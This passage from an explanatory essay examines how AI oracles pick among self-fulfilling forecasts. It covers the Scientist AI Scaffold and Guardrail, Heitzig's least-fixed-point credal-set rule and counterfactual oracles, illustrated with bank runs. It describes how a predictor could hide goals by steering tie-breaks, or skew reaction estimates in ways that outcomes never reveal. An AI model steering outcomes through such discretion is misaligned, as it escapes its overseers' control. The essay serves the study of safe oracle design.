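Whether the target is unique depends partly on the prior over the predictor's own announcements. Suppose someone asks about the original bank without specifying which forecast will be published. If the prior treats every announcement as equally likely, the posterior probability of failure is the average of f(p), which is 0.575. This answer is unique, but publishing it would raise the chance of failure to about 0.72. If the prior instead put all its probability on an announcement of 0.95, the answer would be 0.95, and publishing it would make the chance of failure 0.95. According to a footnote in the paper, a posterior based on a prior that puts all its probability on one fixed point would still be consequence-invariant.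 The prior could therefore hide a tie-break rule.

The Scaffold also relies on the predictor to identify which forecasts would come true. Suppose the predictor overestimates the original bank's chance of failure by 0.11 after any announcement below 0.5. Neither 0.20 nor 0.414 then appears self-consistent, so 0.95 is the only candidate. If the Scaffold publishes 0.95, the forecast comes true, so the outcome does not expose the mistake. The sparsity argument covers this case because the predictor has departed from the posterior, but one mistaken belief about depositors could affect the forecasts for a thousand banks.

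Heitzig warns that any rule a system uses to pick among self-consistent answers gives it discretion, which a capable system could use to steer towards outcomes it prefers. He considers this a plausible way for hidden goals to emerge. In the Scientist AI design, a predictor could steer the choice only through the estimates it gives the Scaffold, and consequence-invariant training wouldn't reward it for doing so.

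The bound also gives little information about harm from the Scaffold's own choice. Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the Guardrail. But they acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large effect, so someone still has to check or assume that the posterior's answers are safe in combination. For the thousand milder banks, the answers' combined safety depends on whether the Scaffold publishes 0.20 or 0.30.

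## Leaving the choice to people or to a fixed rule

The simplest way to take the choice away from a predictor is to have it list every self-consistent forecast and let someone else pick. For the original bank, the list would contain 0.20, 0.414 and 0.95, and a banking regulator could choose to publish 0.20. The predictor would still have to work out how depositors would react to each number, but it would not choose among the forecasts.

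### A menu of forecasts

This works best if the person who reads the list isn't one of the people reacting to the forecast. If the regulator keeps the list to herself, depositors see only the number she publishes and react to it as before. If depositors can read the list, they will react to it too, and the reaction function f doesn't describe how they will respond to three numbers at once. If they respond as they would to the average, about 0.52, the bank's chance of failing is 0.62, which isn't on the list. If they are more cautious and act on the highest number, publishing the list starts a run, even though its purpose was to help people avoid one.

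A list can also be too long to use. The ten unconnected banks had 59,049 self-consistent joint forecasts, which would take the regulator about 82 hours to read at five seconds each. She could choose from ten lists of three instead, but only if trouble at one bank doesn't alarm the depositors of another. For Greaves's Bob at the edge of the chasm, every number from 0 to 1 is on the list. Somebody has to shorten such lists, and if the predictor does it, it regains much of the choice it was meant to lose. If it showed the regulator only 0.414 and 0.95, it would at least double the bank's chance of failing, even though whichever number she published would come true.

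Whoever picks from the list is choosing by utility, like the forecaster who wanted the bank to survive, and is using the predictor to get the outcome they want. That may be acceptable for a regulator who answers to the public. But an investor who has bet on the bank's failure could pick 0.95 from the same list, and his forecast would be just as accurate as the regulator's.

It isn't always clear who ought to choose. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes mention real prediction markets on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person seem desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so the forecast could influence whether potential partners get in touch. If the person could choose between the two forecasts, she would presumably pick the high one, but her potential partners might prefer that she didn't get to choose.

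Rubi and Johannes also consider letting the oracle pick whichever forecast is better for humanity. They object that someone would then have to specify what "better" means, just as for an AI that acts directly in the world, and avoiding that problem was one reason to build an oracle. If a person chooses from a menu of forecasts instead, nobody has to write the goal down in advance. She supplies it with each choice and may never have to state it.

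### Written criteria for the Scaffold

Bengio and colleagues give the choice to the Scaffold. Before it answers a question about y in context x, the Scaffold looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Q is the predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the answer the Scaffold releases. The equation is the condition f(p) = p, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true reaction function. The paper notes that the equation may have several solutions or none.

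If there are several fixed points, the paper accepts audited criteria for choosing among them, including the training objective, calibration on the training records, fixed test suites, how nearly q satisfies the equation, and the predictor's own estimates of harm. Of these, only the estimates of harm can break the bank's tie. The first three measure the predictor's quality, which is the same whichever number the Scaffold releases, and all three numbers satisfy the equation exactly. As an example, the paper suggests preferring the fixed point with the lower predicted probability of the harmful event H. If H is the bank's failure, the Scaffold publishes 0.20, or 0.05 under the mirrored reaction.

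The Guardrail might already have ruled out the other two forecasts. Suppose it blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of failure by 1 or more compared with saying nothing, and that the bank has a 0.20 chance of failing without a forecast. The Guardrail would then block both 0.414, which raises the log-odds by 1.04, and 0.95, which raises them by 4.33. But this comparison assumes that silence is the cautious option, and according to the paper, cases where silence is itself risky need a separate analysis. If a missing forecast alarmed depositors enough to give the bank a 0.45 chance of failing, the Guardrail would count a forecast of 0.414 as an improvement. The Scaffold would then publish 0.20 instead only because of the preference for less harm.

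Choosing the least harmful forecast is still steering. The Scaffold would publish something else if its announcements had different effects, so it is goal-directed in the sense used here. Bengio and colleagues accept this. They describe the guarded system as intentionally sensitive to consequences, and they aim to put any such agency into explicit rules that people can inspect. This is an advantage over a preference hidden inside a predictor, because an auditor can read the criterion, try it on the mirrored bank, and object to it.

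Depositors would have no reason to doubt the forecasts' accuracy, because about 200 of every thousand banks with a forecast of 0.20 would fail. A bank that was going to fail whatever anyone announced would have only one self-consistent forecast, and the Scaffold would publish it. But depositors who know about the criterion might still suspect that the forecasts are too optimistic. If they did, the reaction function would change and 0.20 might stop being self-consistent.

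The harder problem is defining harm. Bengio and colleagues leave this to people and call it a very difficult normative question. They say a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. In their design, they say, H need not be perfect, because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis of the system. But if the Scaffold also uses H to break ties, H determines which of several acceptable forecasts comes true. Suppose the bank's managers are stealing from it, so depositors lose more the longer it stays open. If H is "the bank fails this week", the Scaffold publishes 0.20. If H is "depositors lose most of their savings", it may publish 0.95. Because both criteria are explicit, an auditor could confirm that the Scaffold had followed either one.

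When no forecast is self-consistent, the paper allows the Scaffold to release one that comes as close as possible. This happens with the road that drivers avoid once the forecast reaches 0.5, which cuts the chance of a jam from 0.9 to 0.1. To two decimal places, the closest forecasts are 0.50, which misses by 0.40, and 0.49, which misses by 0.41. The Scaffold therefore publishes 0.50, and the road is probably clear. If avoiding the road worked slightly better and cut the chance of a jam to 0.05, a forecast of 0.50 would miss by 0.45. The Scaffold would then publish 0.49, and the road would probably be jammed.

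### Forecasts for a world without readers

Another way to avoid the choice is to ask the oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. This question has only one correct answer, called the baseline, which is 0.20 for the original bank. Rubi and Johannes describe a training method for such "counterfactual" oracles and credit the original proposal to Armstrong. The developers hide the oracle's answers to a small, random share of questions until the event is over, and they train the oracle only on those questions.

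Heitzig thinks this gives up too much. People consult an oracle to be informed, and being informed changes what they do, so he sees nothing wrong with an answer that affects the outcome it predicts. A counterfactual oracle avoids choosing among self-consistent answers, but it doesn't tell people what will happen once they have read its answer, which is what they want to know. Suppose a rumour about the bank is circulating, and its chance of failing would be 0.50 if nobody published a forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.50. Some depositors read this and withdraw their money, which raises the chance to 0.575. The answer therefore understates the risk for the people who relied on it.

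Hiding an answer may not remove its influence either. Rubi and Johannes point out that users who want to know something will ask again in different words. The developers may hide one answer while people act on another with the same content. Scoring the hidden answer then trains the oracle on an outcome that its other answer influenced.

Other oracles cause a similar problem. Suppose two companies each have a counterfactual oracle, and each oracle assumes that depositors will ignore its own forecast and read the other's. If they announce p₁ and p₂, each is correct under its own assumption when p₁ = f(p₂) and p₂ = f(p₁). Because the bank's reaction function never falls, this can happen only if the two forecasts are equal, at 0.20, 0.414 or 0.95. These are the original three fixed points, even though neither oracle takes its own influence into account. Something similar can happen with a single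 oracle, because if it predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, it may predict that people with an important question would build another one.

To fill this gap, Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle predict a world in which a much simpler forecaster has replaced it. In the bank example, the oracle answers 0.20 if the replacement always announces 0.30, and 0.95 if the replacement always announces 0.70. The replacement acts as the tie-break rule, so whoever designs it makes the choice.

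### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig keeps the original question but has the oracle answer with a credal set, which is a set of probabilities, instead of a single number. The reaction function f must then also accept sets, so f(C) is the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. When C has one member, f(C) is the old reaction to a single forecast, and when C is empty, which amounts to announcing nothing, f(C) is the baseline.

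He calls a set C strongly self-consistent if

{f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C} = C.

The left side is the set of all probabilities that could result from announcing some part of C, including all of it or none of it. The condition requires this set to equal C. One way to read this is that the answer remains correct whichever part of it people hear, and contains only numbers that could come about in this way. The baseline is always included because the empty set is a subset of every set.

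Many sets may pass this test, so the oracle still needs a rule for picking one. Heitzig's oracle reports the smallest self-consistent set, which lies inside all the others. To see that this set exists, let F(C) stand for the left side of the equation. Enlarging C can only add to F(C), so F is monotone. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone operator on sets of probabilities has a least fixed point, which here is the smallest self-consistent set.

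For the proof, call a set C "closed off" if F(C) ⊆ C, so that announcing any part of it never leads outside it. The full range from 0 to 1 is closed off, so at least one such set exists. Let L be the set of numbers that belong to every closed-off set.

1. L lies inside every closed-off set C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this holds for all of them, F(L) lies inside L.
2. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L). So F(L) is closed off too, and L must lie inside it.
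3. L and F(L) lie inside each other, so they are equal. Every self-consistent set is closed off, so L also lies inside all of them.

The proof doesn't require f to be continuous, so an answer exists even for the road where no single forecast comes true. If people don't react, the answer is a single number, the ordinary forecast. The rule also doesn't depend on whether a number is high or low or whether an outcome is good. Asking about survival instead of failure therefore gives an equivalent answer, with each forecast p replaced by 1 − p, which was not true of the smallest-number rule.

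In principle, the oracle can find the set by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. The first step gives the baseline, the second adds the reaction to announcing the baseline, and each later step adds the reactions to every part of the set so far. If f is continuous, these steps approach the least fixed point, provided the oracle also includes any number they come arbitrarily close to.

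### Two answers for the founder

Heitzig works this out for the founder whose startup has self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, of which 0.8 is unstable. Her chance of success is 0.4 if she hears no forecast. He also assumes that ambiguity unsettles her, so hearing a wide range of probabilities moves her chance back towards 0.4.

Starting from nothing, the oracle gets 0.40, then 0.31, then 0.27, and so on downwards. The least fixed point consists of every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated points between 0.26 and 0.40. It contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The baseline of 0.4 is in the lower basin, so the calculation never reaches the optimistic forecasts, and the founder doesn't learn that they were possible.

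The second answer comes from an "even-handed" variant, which reports the smallest self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all the self-consistent single forecasts. For the founder, this is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. If she hears it, her chance of success is about 0.41, almost the same as if she had never asked. Heitzig leaves open whether it is better to say as little as possible, as in the first answer, or to treat all the self-fulfilling forecasts alike.

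### From the baseline to the equilibrium

An answer with isolated points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may report only intervals. He assumes that, for single forecasts, f is continuous and never decreases. He also assumes that announcing a range never produces a reaction outside the range of reactions to its individual members. The founder breaks this second condition, which is why her first answer has gaps. These assumptions simplify the rule. The oracle starts at the baseline a, re-forecasts until it settles at some p*, and reports the interval between a and p*.

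Since the result of re-forecasting depends on where it starts, Heitzig's rule specifies the starting point in advance and includes it in the answer.

For the original bank, the baseline is 0.20 and re-forecasting stays there, so the oracle reports only 0.20. If a rumour has raised the baseline to 0.50, re-forecasting ends at 0.95, and the oracle reports 0.50 to 0.95. The even-handed variant reports 0.20 to 0.95 in both cases.

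The oracle can't settle what depositors do with a range. The table assumes that they react to its midpoint, which satisfies Heitzig's condition.

| Baseline (chance of failure if nobody publishes) | Interval rule | Chance of failure once published | Even-handed variant | Chance of failure once published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.72 |
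| 0.42 | 0.42 to 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.72 |

Every chance of failure in the table lies inside the published range, so every answer is correct. But in the first row, the even-handed answer turns a fairly safe bank into one that will probably fail, because calm depositors learn from it that a run is possible, as they would from a published menu.

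Heitzig rejects the alternative of reporting the interval from the baseline to the nearest stable fixed point, and the bank example shows why. With a baseline of 0.50, the nearest stable fixed point is 0.20, so the oracle would report a range of 0.20 to 0.50. If all depositors react to the top of that range, as they would to a forecast of 0.50, the chance of failure is 0.575, which is outside the range.

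Heitzig proposes his rule as a tie-break for the Scaffold in Bengio and colleagues' design. A neural network would predict what follows each possible report, and a separate search would find the least fixed point. Developers would train the network only for accuracy and would not reward it for where the search ended. He acknowledges that their Scaffold releases a single answer while his rule produces a set. The Guardrail could still use a set by checking the highest probability of harm in it and referring unclear cases to a person.

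The method is harder to carry out when answers contain several numbers. Heitzig approximates these sets with shapes whose sides face a limited number of directions, and proves that the error is at most 3d/k, where d is the number of numbers in the answer and k controls how many directions are available. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 for three numbers requires a k of 900, or about 5.8 billion directions. For a single probability, the oracle only has to round the ends of the interval outwards, for example to two decimal places.

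### What silence would have brought

A rule without discretion can still favour some outcomes. Heitzig's interval rule favours whichever stable fixed point re-forecasting reaches from the baseline, and he admits that the baseline's basin can "capture" the answer. Suppose rumours are circulating about a thousand banks, each with a baseline probability of failure of 0.50, so that about 500 fail if nobody publishes a forecast. If the oracle publishes 0.50 to 0.95 for each bank and depositors react to the midpoint, about 950 fail. A forecast of 0.20 for each would also have come true, and only about 200 would have failed.

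The oracle in this example has no goal, and no hidden preference could have influenced the rule, which is what Heitzig set out to achieve. But a rule without discretion prevents anyone from intervening to save 750 banks. The least-harm criterion would save them, though it would rely on somebody's definition of harm.

People also influence the result by choosing the rule, which means deciding between the least set and the even-handed one, and between intervals and sets of any shape. Because they make these decisions once for all questions, they could not easily use them to favour a particular bank. The baseline is easier to exploit. Someone who wanted a bank to fail could spread a rumour that raised its baseline from 0.41 to 0.42, and the oracle's answer would then cause the failure.

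A predictor could get the same result through its estimate of the reaction function, without changing anything in the world. The rule settles what to report only once that function is known, and the oracle has to rely on the predictor's estimate of it. Heitzig lists how to estimate it as an open question, because outcomes are observed only for the reports the oracle actually makes. If the true baseline is 0.41 and the predictor estimates it at 0.42, the oracle publishes 0.42 to 0.95 and the bank's chance of failing rises to 0.92. That chance is inside the published range, so the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake. To find it, developers would have to withhold forecasts for some banks and count how many failed. Estimating the baseline to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 10,000 banks.
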